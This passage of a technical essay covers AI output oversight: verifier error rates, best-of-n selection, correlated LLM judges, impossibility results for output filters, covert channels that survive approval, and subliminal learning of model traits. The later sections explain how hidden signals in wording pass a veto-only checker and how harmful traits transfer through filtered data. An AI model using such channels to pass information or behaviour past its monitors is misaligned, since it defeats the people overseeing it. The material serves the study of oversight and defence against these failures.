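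Backtracking and trial completions are slow, and much of the work in 2026 is on corrections that add little delay when used. Grammars are well suited to this because the software that checks text against them already tracks the state of the text, such as which brackets are open and which words could still be completed.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to estimate V from that record and the candidate token. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 texts freely, noted which were valid, and fitted the small model in at most five minutes. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the simpler of their two main versions cut the average KL divergence from the correct distribution, from 0.165 to 0.038. It took 2.52 seconds per text, compared with 2.97 for plain blocking and 16.62 for a method that learns its correction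 while sampling. It was probably faster than plain blocking because it avoided openings that force a long completion. Database queries were harder, and although it beat plain blocking on three of the four they tried, the divergence rose from 0.25 to 0.38 on the only one that joined two tables.

Preventing texts that never finish adds almost no generation time. Dang and colleagues block any token after which no valid text would fit in the remaining length. On a task where a model calls software functions in JSON, every output was valid, compared with about 95 per cent for ordinary blocking. Generation took 1.10 times as long as with no veto, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary blocking.

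They also built a version that estimates how likely the valid endings are, using a simplified statistical copy of the language model. This version took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation, and its benefit depended on how many texts the system developed side by side. On database queries with eight texts, it got 69.1 per cent right, against 67.2 for ordinary blocking and 69.0 for the length check, so the length check gave nearly all of the improvement and takes little computation. With a single text, the new version did worse than ordinary blocking, at 56.2 against 59.8 per cent.

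A developer can change the proposer instead of correcting the veto, so that fewer of its proposals are blocked. The distortion at each token is ln(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gives to valid tokens, and Z depends on what the model has already read. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) therefore has a model write a draft without the grammar, then read that draft while writing the final version under the grammar. The draft makes valid tokens more likely, which reduces the distortion.

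Tuccio and colleagues also train the model while the grammar restricts its output. The reward is high when the model as it was before this training assigns the output a high probability and can reconstruct the input from it, so no human-written answers are needed. This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over always taking the most probable permitted token, across three tasks and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Generating a text took no extra computation.

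## When the overseer approves bad outputs by mistake

So far the shop's checker has recognized most bad drafts. Suppose instead that a customer abroad asks how much import duty they can claim back on returned boots, and the assistant gets the sum right in only 10 drafts out of 100. The checker approves 90 per cent of the right answers (its *true approval rate*, T) and 5 per cent of the wrong ones (its *false approval rate*, F).

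Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are right and the checker approves 90 of them. The other 900 are wrong and it approves 45. If the system redraws until the checker approves, the customer gets a right answer 90 times out of 135, or 67 per cent of the time, even though the checker catches 19 wrong drafts out of 20. In general, if g is the share of the proposer's drafts that are good,

share of released outputs that are good = gT / [gT + (1 − g)F]

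The denominator is the acceptance rate, so the average number of drafts per approval is 1 over that rate, here 1/0.135, or 7.4. Odds are often easier to work with. Before checking, the odds that a draft is right are 1 to 9. An approval multiplies them by T/F, which is 18, and makes them 2 to 1.

| Good drafts (g) | True approval (T) | False approval (F) | Released outputs that are good | Average drafts |
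|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% | 10.1 |
| 10% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 17.1 |

Cutting the false approval rate from 5 to 1 per cent helps a great deal and requires fewer than three extra drafts per answer. The last two rows show the same checker on an easier and a harder question, and most of the drafts it approves for the harder one are wrong.

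T − F, a common summary of a checker, can mislead on its own. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that redrawing closes a share g(T − F)/a of the gap between the proposer's own accuracy and perfection, where a is the acceptance rate. When good drafts are rare, this share depends almost entirely on F. Between the table's first two rows, T − F rises only from 0.85 to 0.89, but the share rises from 63 to 90 per cent.

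### More draws, same ceiling

It is tempting to think that a more patient system would do better than 67 per cent. It wouldn't, because each draft is a fresh draw. If the checker has rejected 50 drafts and approves the 51st, that draft is exactly as likely to be right as if it had come first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of releasing a good output within n drafts as the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the checker approves anything at all:

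chance of a good release = [gT/a] · [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

More drafts raise only the second factor. For the duty question, with a fallback if nothing passes:

| Drafts allowed | Right answer sent | Wrong answer sent | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

Requesting more drafts after a veto therefore makes wrong answers more than seven times as common. If the fallback is harmless and a wrong answer is expensive, the shop may prefer to stop after one draft.

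An editor with the same judgement does much better. Suppose the editor makes the same approval mistakes, but replaces each rejected draft with the right answer instead of asking for another. Then only the 4.5 per cent of first drafts that slip through are wrong, and 95.5 per cent of customers get the right answer. Even an editor who botches one replacement in five gets 78 per cent right. Redrawing gives the checker a new chance to make a mistake with every draft, while editing gives it only one. (The editor does need to know how to calculate the duty, which the checker may not.)

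### What a stricter threshold can do

Many checkers score each draft, and the system approves drafts that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. This raises the ceiling only if F falls by a larger proportion than T, because T and F affect the ceiling only through their ratio.

Suppose three checkers all approve 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones at the ordinary threshold. At a strict one they differ:

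| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Released answers that are right | Average drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.5% | 91% | 20 |
| B | 45% | 2.5% | 67% | 15 |
| C | 10% | 2.5% | 31% | 31 |

Checker A makes the shop pay for more drafts, but the answers improve. Checker B doubles the shop's spending without improving the answers. Checker C is most confident in answers that contain a persuasive kind of mistake, so requiring more confidence before approval makes the answers worse.

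Dorner and colleagues work this out in general, using the curve that plots T against F as the threshold varies. Redrawing at a given threshold depends on one point of that curve. As the threshold rises, the system moves towards the curve's origin, where the checker approves almost nothing, and the curve's slope there fixes the limit. If the slope is s, the share of good outputs approaches

sg / [sg + (1 − g)]

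With g at 10 per cent and a slope of 50, the share of approved outputs that are good can reach 85 per cent. It can reach 100 per cent only if T/F grows without limit, or if some good outputs score higher than any bad one.

This makes the result hard to forecast, because a trial with a small budget tests the other end of the curve. The three checkers above would look identical in any test at the ordinary threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that any record of accuracy up to a given budget is consistent with some checkers whose accuracy eventually goes to zero and others whose accuracy goes to 100 per cent. If the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always indicates a more reliable draft, accuracy can't fall, but it may stop improving immediately or rise to 100 per cent.

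The same pattern appeared in experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models on school mathematics. On one question, best-of-n had nearly the same accuracy with each of several checkers for up to three drafts, but with more drafts its accuracy depended on the checker. Over a whole set of questions, a checker with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at small budgets and noticeably worse at larger ones.

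Measuring the strict end directly takes many labelled drafts. If a checker approves none of 300 wrong answers, its false approval rate is probably below 1 per cent. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 91 to 100 per cent for the duty question, and from 48 to 100 per cent for a question the assistant gets right once in 100 drafts.

A strict threshold also assumes that the system can try again. Iyengar looked at software agents fixing real bugs, with a language model estimating whether each fix was correct. With one attempt per bug and no checker, the agents fixed 32.5 per cent. Discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1 per cent, since the checker threw away correct fixes and nothing replaced them. With four or more attempts, strictness began to pay. (That comparison counts a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, which an operator might not.)

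### Why redrawing beats best-of-n at equal cost

Best-of-n always draws n drafts, even if the first one is fine. Redrawing stops as soon as the checker approves a draft, which leaves more drafts for cases where the early ones are poor. With the imperfect checker from the duty question, redrawing gets 67 per cent right using 7.4 drafts on average, while best-of-eight gets 46 per cent right.

Dorner and colleagues also derive the accuracy of best-of-n for any checker. Suppose one of the n drafts is bad, and a share F of bad drafts would outscore it. Another draft scores lower than this one with probability

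ψ(F) = (1 − g)(1 − F) + g[1 − T(F)]

The bad draft wins if all n − 1 others score lower. Averaging over F, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and adding up over the n drafts gives

accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − n(1 − g) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF

The whole curve matters here, but for large n nearly all the weight is near the origin. Redrawing's advantage therefore shrinks as budgets grow, and the two methods converge to the same limit. In the experiments on full sets of questions, redrawing did better at small budgets and best-of-n caught up at large ones. Best-of-n also has practical advantages, since the amount of computation is known in advance and all the drafts can be generated at once.

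### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The overseer was each collection's original set of software tests, which misses many bugs. They used much larger sets of tests, written later, to determine whether a program was correct. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

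In one exercise, the program has to return only the positive numbers from a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Redrawing can't filter out a program like that, because it passes the tests every time it is drawn.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its approved programs that were wrong. For several weaker models, that share was so large that even with unlimited attempts, their approved programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The wrong programs that were approved were also harder to read, for instance because they ignored the naming style the prompt asked for.

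In a later analysis that included some of the same programs, Iyengar found that the tests approve a larger share of the wrong programs when the model is stronger, with 1.5 per cent approved for Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because strong models write fewer wrong programs. These tests approve every correct program, so T is 1. If a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and F is 31 per cent, 97 per cent of its passing programs are correct, compared with 88 per cent for a weak model that is right 10 per cent of the time with an F of 1.5 per cent. But an operator who measures F with one model and then upgrades to a better one will underestimate F for the new model.

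#### The best number of attempts

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a system should make when a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, no program as 0, and a wrong program as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing time was free. With a high enough loss, it was best to make no attempts at all.

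Late approvals are less reliable overall because requests differ in difficulty, even though approvals on any given request are equally reliable however late they come. Easy requests tend to get an approval early, so late approvals come mostly from hard requests, where an approved answer is less likely to be right. Suppose half the shop's questions are easy, with 50 per cent of drafts right, and half are hard, with 1 per cent right. The checker approves 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones on both kinds.

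| Approval comes on draft | Share of those approvals that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 19% |

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, another draft is worth having only while at least 80 per cent of the approvals it adds are right, so the shop should stop after two drafts. If the harm and benefit are equal, it should stop after five.

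The exercises are simple and the models old, so the particular numbers matter less than the pattern. At low losses, the best number of attempts was also much higher for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Selecting for the scorer's mistakes

With a scorer like checker C, drawing more drafts can make the released output worse in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues analyse this for best-of-n. With e² and C as before (the scorer's average squared error and the coverage coefficient), and leaving out constants and logarithms, the released output falls short of the target's quality by at most about

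C/n + √(n · e²)

A larger batch is more likely to contain something good, so the C/n term shrinks as n grows. It is also more likely to contain something the scorer badly overrates, so the other term grows. In some cases the loss does grow this way.

An example shows where the square root comes from. If a scorer's typical error e is 0.01, then e² is 0.0001. All of that error could come from one draft in 100 that the scorer overrates by 0.1, or from one draft in 10,000 that is worthless but gets a perfect score. A test on ordinary drafts would probably miss the second fault, but best-of-10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including such a draft, and it releases that draft if no other scores as high.

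In their experiments with one small scoring model, OASST, best-of-n first improved answers to school mathematics questions and then made them worse. At 8,192 drafts, Phi-3-Mini's accuracy was 5.6 per cent lower than with no selection. According to Dorner and colleagues' theory, when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n can get worse on a question only if the curve isn't concave, so on at least some questions the top-scoring answers must have been less reliable than answers with somewhat lower scores.

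#### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The editor who occasionally sent a favourite email showed that a small KL divergence can hide a huge increase in one rare output. Suppose now that one draft in a million contains a disastrous error and the scorer gives it full marks. Consider three ways of allowing a shift of at most 0.69 nats:

- Redrawing with half of all drafts approved shifts the output by exactly 0.69 nats. No output becomes more than twice as likely, so at most two releases in a million are disastrous.
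- A limit of 2 on the coefficient C also keeps the divergence at or below 0.69 nats. Under that limit, up to one release in 1,000 can be disastrous.
- A limit of 0.69 nats, with no other restriction, lets the disastrous draft make up nearly 7 per cent of releases.

A limit on KL divergence permits so much because KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of how much likelier each output has become. Making a one-in-a-million output 68,000 times likelier adds only about 11 to that logarithm, and the output then makes up only 7 per cent of the releases being averaged. C averages the ratio itself, so the same change would push it above 4,000. A system that searches for high scores will tend to use whatever change the limit permits to favour outputs that the scorer overrates. So although best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n nats, this does not limit harm. Best-of-n also makes no output more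 than n times likelier, but that still permits a lot at n = 10,000.

#### A remedy that only accepts or rejects

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a lottery of the kind described earlier, in which the overseer approves each draft with a certain probability. The system looks for the distribution with the highest value of

average score − (β/2) · (C − 1)

where C compares the new distribution with the base and β sets how cautious to be. In the solution, each draft becomes (score − λ)/β times as likely as before, or gets probability zero if that number is negative. The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system estimates it from a batch of drafts, then goes through drafts one at a time and approves each with a probability proportional to its factor.

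Suppose 90 per cent of drafts score 0.5 and 10 per cent score 0.7. With β at 0.1, λ is 0.42. The 0.5 drafts become 0.8 times as likely and the 0.7 drafts become 2.8 times as likely. A worthless draft that the scorer wrongly rates at 1 becomes 5.8 times as likely. With β at 0.01, the system approves only the 0.7 drafts and the overrated one, which becomes 40 times as likely. Drawing more drafts doesn't change these factors. Under a KL penalty with the same weight, the overrated draft would get almost all the probability even if it turned up once in a million tries, like the strange email earlier.

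The operator sets the amount of caution with β and can use as many drafts as the budget allows. The guarantee matches, up to a constant, the best that any selection method can achieve. In the experiment where best-of-n lowered Phi-3-Mini's performance by 5.6 per cent, the remedy raised it by 0.9 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Across twelve combinations of task and scoring model, it did better than best-of-8,192 in eight and worse in four, though many of the differences were small compared with the noise. The researchers also picked the best β for each comparison, which favours their method. With better scoring models, plain best-of-n still performed well.

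If the lottery rejects every draft in the budget, the published procedure releases one more draft without checking it. A shop worried about wrong answers would send its fallback instead.

Caution also has a price. Mukherjee and colleagues show that if C can't exceed some limit, even an overseer who never errs can raise the share of good outputs only to

g + √[g(1 − g)(C − 1)]

until this reaches 1. For the duty question, with 10 per cent of drafts right, a limit of 2 on C caps accuracy at 40 per cent. Reaching 100 per cent requires a C of 10.

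### Which checkers help which proposers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as proposers and checkers on nine kinds of task. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of its approved answers that are right minus the proposer's accuracy. This measure is more informative than the checker's accuracy, because if a proposer is right 90 per cent of the time, a checker that approves everything is also 90 per cent accurate but adds nothing.

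The gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the proposer, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. This is probably partly because some proposers had already checked their work, which left fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models rechecked their work unprompted in 96 and 73 per cent of answers respectively, against 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Similarity also seems to matter, since checkers approved more of the proposer's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

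Checkers also helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. Someone can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking an obscure fact usually requires knowing it.

To test their measure, the researchers let 144 pairs of models redraw up to ten times. The measure predicted which pairs gained most, and was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. But it overestimates the gain from unlimited redrawing when questions vary in difficulty. In the shop's mix of easy and hard questions, 86 per cent of approved first drafts are right. If the system redraws until the overseer approves an answer to every question, only 55 per cent of the answers are right, because all the hard questions now get answers too.

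### Several checkers voting

If one checker makes mistakes, several could check each output. Watts and Sokol tested this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using GPT-4o-mini and a mathematics problem where the user insists on a wrong answer. The model gave in or made another error in 62 of 100 tries. A single check by the same model approved 73 per cent of right answers and 21 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, 32 per cent of released answers would be wrong.

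They then ran six checks on each draft and drew new drafts until one got enough approvals. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match a threshold of three.) If the six votes are independent, a threshold of three raises the true approval rate to 95 per cent and lowers the false approval rate to 11 per cent. Of 1,000 released answers, 15.6 per cent were wrong, close to the prediction, and the answers cost 6.6 times as much as unchecked ones. In another test, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 gave away a password in 22 per cent of replies without checks and 3.2 per cent with them.

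Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can keep falling exponentially as spending rises, provided that the checkers approve some good output more often than every bad one. They estimate that one failure in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the mathematics task. That estimate rests on 100 sampled drafts, which would probably not include a bad answer that turns up once in 1,000. Suppose there is such an answer, and each checker approves it 99 per cent of the time. With many checkers and a moderate threshold, it passes along with all the good answers, and the failure rate can't fall below about one in 380. If the operator instead requires 20 checkers to all approve, this bad answer makes up more than half of the released answers. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can confirm the proof's condition when there are so many possible responses.

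#### Shared blind spots

A common choice is to approve an output only if several checks all approve it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) runs its checker several times and accepts a mathematical proof only if every run accepts it. Each added run can only turn approvals into rejections, so the system approves fewer bad proofs but also fewer good ones.

For redrawing, what matters is which falls faster. Return to the duty question and its checker, with a true approval rate of 90 per cent and a false approval rate of 5 per cent. In the table's last column, half of the wrong answers that get past one checker get past all of them, while everything else remains independent:

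| Checkers who must all approve | Right answers, all errors independent | Right answers, half of false approvals shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 61% |

When checkers share a blind spot, adding a second one improves the results, but each one after that makes them worse. Each extra checker rejects more good answers through its own errors, but it can't reject the wrong answers that all the checkers miss.

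Measurements suggest that language models share a lot of their errors. A standard way to express this is the *effective number of votes*. If n checkers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is only as steady as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent checkers. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel agreed with the human majority 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent, while a simulated panel with independent errors reached about 94 per cent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Many of the items are ambiguous, however, so some of the "errors"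 may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. In product labelling, *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, though the panel still did better than any single member.

Even strong models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them may add little accuracy or even reduce it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a general benchmark, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three independent judges who were each right 92 per cent of the time would reach 98 per cent by majority vote, but these models reached only 93.3 per cent. On questions about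 safety, they averaged 71 per cent individually and 68 per cent by majority vote.

Choosing a checker from a different model family may not make its errors more independent. Among the leading models, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as among Google's own models. Errors were much less correlated between leading and weaker models, at only 0.07, but the weaker models also made more of them. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones gave mixed results. The majority of all eleven was right more often than the majority of the top three on the safety questions (71 against 68 per cent), but less often on the general benchmark (91.5 against 93.3 per cent).

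Iyengar shows that a majority vote raises the ceiling exactly when it increases T/F, because the odds depend on that ratio. When eight language models judged an older Llama model's answers, voting did not meet this condition on school competition mathematics. At least six of the eight judges approved a third of the wrong answers. Going from one vote to the majority of nine raised approval of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and final accuracy barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, voting cut the approval of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four drafts per question and 4.8 points with 64.

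Votes also use money that could pay for more drafts. When each vote cost as much as a draft, always using nine votes scored 1.7 points below the best split of the budget on the mathematics problems and 3.8 points below it on the science questions. Always using one vote fell 0.1 points short on mathematics and 2.6 points short on science. Using a small labelled sample of the same kind of question to choose the number of votes came within 0.1 points of the best split on both.

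## Harm that cannot be seen in the output

A better checker could have found the wrong duty calculations, because the errors were visible in the emails, but some harm doesn't show in the text at all. Suppose the shop's assistant opens an email with "Hello" if the customer has a bank card saved on the site and with "Hi" otherwise, and a thief who can read the emails knows this. Both greetings are polite, so the checker approves both. The checker can't change an email it approves, so the signal stays in. An editor who rewrote each email in their own words would probably destroy the signal, even without knowing it existed.

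*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of removal to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15 per cent of inputs. Someone who wants x + y can pick a random number u, have the program work out x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out, and a fault in the program's answer for x + y doesn't matter because the program never adds those two numbers directly. After several repeats with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An overseer with only a veto could run the same test and reject any answer that failed it, but the user would then get no answer.

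The trick depends on the structure of addition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for several other families of functions and show that no method works without some assumption about what the right answers look like. Emails have no such structure, so an editor can only hope that rewording them disrupts any harm hidden in the old wording.

### How much an approved email can carry

An output that the proposer produces with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, by the same count as for selection. Suppose each token of an email is worth one bit on average, like a coin toss between two equally natural words. A 300-token email then carries about 300 bits. Redrawing at acceptance rate a makes every approved email 1/a times likelier, so

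bits in an approved output = log₂(1/base(x)) − log₂(1/a)

A checker who approves half of the drafts removes one of the email's roughly 300 bits of information. One who approves only one draft in 1,000 removes about ten and leaves 290, which is enough for a 256-bit encryption key or a message of 61 letters. To remove every bit, the checker would have to accept only one particular email, which would take about 10⁹⁰ drafts on average. Nearly all of this information is normally harmless variation in wording, but something could be hidden in it, and a veto hardly reduces it.

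If an editor replaces each draft with one of fifty stock replies, each reply can carry at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information, whatever the draft contained. An editor who rewords drafts freely still has to keep their substance. If an email recommends one of eight pairs of boots, that choice can carry 3 bits, which no faithful rewording can remove. Over 1,000 such emails, the choices can carry 3,000 bits.

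### Outputs that no filter can tell apart

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some proposers and some kinds of harm, no practical filter on outputs can work. Their theorem has four main premises:

- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that the best-known design is secure, but cryptographers have long experience with the kind of calculation it uses.
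- The proposer's ordinary outputs vary a lot, as they do for most language models.
- Harm means whatever the output eventually causes in the world. Neither the proposer nor the filter can look this up, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs. Working it out may take far more computation than either of them has.
- The filter reads the prompt and the answer, and approves or rejects. It may use more computation than the proposer, but only an "efficient" amount, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

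Given these premises, for any such language model there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure of harm. No efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's ordinary ones noticeably better than by guessing. In the terms used earlier for checkers that make mistakes, the filter's true and false approval rates are almost equal, so the shop learns almost nothing from an approval. If one draft in ten came from the harmful model, about one release in ten would too, however many drafts the filter rejected.

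Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, and that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". In other words, it won't work to have an untrusted system do the thinking while another decides what is safe to release. The later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, and that auditors need access to a model's internals.

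These conclusions go somewhat beyond the theorem. The theorem already covers filters with more computing power than the proposer, so matching the proposer's resources would not be enough. The filter would have to keep up with whatever processes the output starts. The proof also shows only that filters without access to the internals can fail, not that access would fix the problem.

#### Filters that may edit

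Ball and colleagues also show limits on a filter that may alter a user's prompt before the model reads it. If someone can build a *watermark*, a hidden statistical mark in a text, that survives a certain class of edits, then some model and source of prompts will defeat any efficient filter restricted to those edits. The filter can't tell the prompts from innocent ones, and any prompt it lets through still produces a harmful answer after editing. This result assumes that the model and whoever writes the prompts share a secret key, which the main theorem on outputs does not require.

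The result doesn't apply to an editor who may change anything. No known watermark survives every possible edit, because an editor can always delete the text and start again. What an editor can remove therefore depends on how much of the original they have to keep.

### Objections to the impossibility result

Many harms, such as a promised refund, are easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues accept this, and say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. The theorem allows the measure of harm to be very hard to compute, so it has no bearing on a checker that looks for refund promises. But defending output filters on these grounds means giving up on harms that don't show in a single text, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain kinds of client.

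Suppose the shop's assistant may offer vouchers at its discretion, and it offers them to only 10 per cent of customers from one district and 20 per cent of the rest. A checker who reads the emails one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. Someone comparing the records would need about 200 emails from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, and by then those emails would already have been sent.

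#### Rejecting whatever the overseer doesn't understand

An overseer could also refuse anything it can't fully understand. This is consistent with the theorem, because a filter that rejects everything lets no harm through. But when harmful outputs look just like ordinary ones, the filter has to reject both at nearly the same rate. To stop 999 in 1,000 harmful outputs, it must also reject about 999 in 1,000 ordinary ones.

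An overseer that knows more about what makes an output acceptable can reject fewer acceptable outputs. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes a 2020 method for classifiers that may decline to answer. In the shop, the checker would have a collection of past emails with correct verdicts, and a family of rules that might explain those verdicts. For each new email, the checker looks for two rules that fit every past verdict but disagree about this email. If two such rules exist, it rejects the email as unclear. Otherwise, every rule that fits the past verdicts gives the same verdict on the new email, and that verdict must be right because the true rule is among them.

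For example, "never refund after thirty days" and "never refund after thirty days unless the boots are faulty" may both fit a record with no emails about faulty boots. It would then be unclear whether the first email about faulty boots was acceptable, so the checker would reject it. With enough past emails, the checker rarely rejects a good email of the usual kind.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to the family and the family is not too complex. A refund policy might meet these conditions, but it's hard to see what family of rules would cover the long-run effects of a business plan. The method can also reject many new ideas, which are often the reason for using a capable proposer.

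Understanding what an email means doesn't close the hidden channel either, since the checker understood both "Hello" and "Hi". To block that code, the checker would have to know why the assistant chose one greeting over the other, or allow only one greeting. A designer can restrict the whole output in the same way. If the assistant may only choose one of four buttons, each choice carries at most two bits, and the checker can think through all four in advance. But the assistant then can't answer a question that the buttons don't cover.

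#### Are the models too contrived to matter?

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful model in the proof is artificial. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the proof of the companion theorem on prompts also builds a new malicious model and doesn't show that any model already in use is unsafe. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which people had treated as a theoretical curiosity before attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

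That precedent is relevant where someone has a motive to build a malicious model. It is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce one by accident. Still, anyone who dismisses the theorem as contrived needs a reason to believe their own proposer isn't the harmful kind, and the theorem shows that they can't get one from reading its outputs. They would need to know how the developer trained it, or to examine its internals.

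### A preference hidden in numbers

Ordinary language models can also pass on information that readers can't find, even when nobody designed them to. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the first experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any output that broke the required format or referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining sequences. After this training, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. They called this *subliminal learning*. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

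The filter in these experiments is a veto, and it rejected 23 to 38 per cent of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). By the count above, rejecting 38 per cent removes only 0.7 bits from each surviving sequence, while ten random three-digit numbers can carry about 98 bits.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates it, if the two models share the same starting parameters, one small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its content, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. So if the shop trains its next assistant on approved emails, the new assistant could pick up a leaning of the old one even if the checker was right to approve every email.

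Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model can pass a preference to another through wording alone. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, then instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase the sentences. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words linked to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, it named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when the teacher loved dolphins, and eagles 11.1 points more often when the teacher loved eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

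The effect hardly changed when the sentences insulted the animal. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased statements such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A checker looking for praise of dolphins would have approved all of these paraphrases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the paraphrasing result with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a preference for tigers. It traces the effect to a single direction in the numbers the model computes internally.

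#### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. In their experiments with open models, the effect first grew and then shrank as the add-on got larger, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. In one test, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when tested without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

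This makes accidental transfer less worrying for a developer who trains all the parameters, but it does little to reassure the shop, which would probably use a cheap method such as LoRA and keep the same system prompt. Some of the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues couldn't examine its training method because OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

### Filtering the data or rewording it

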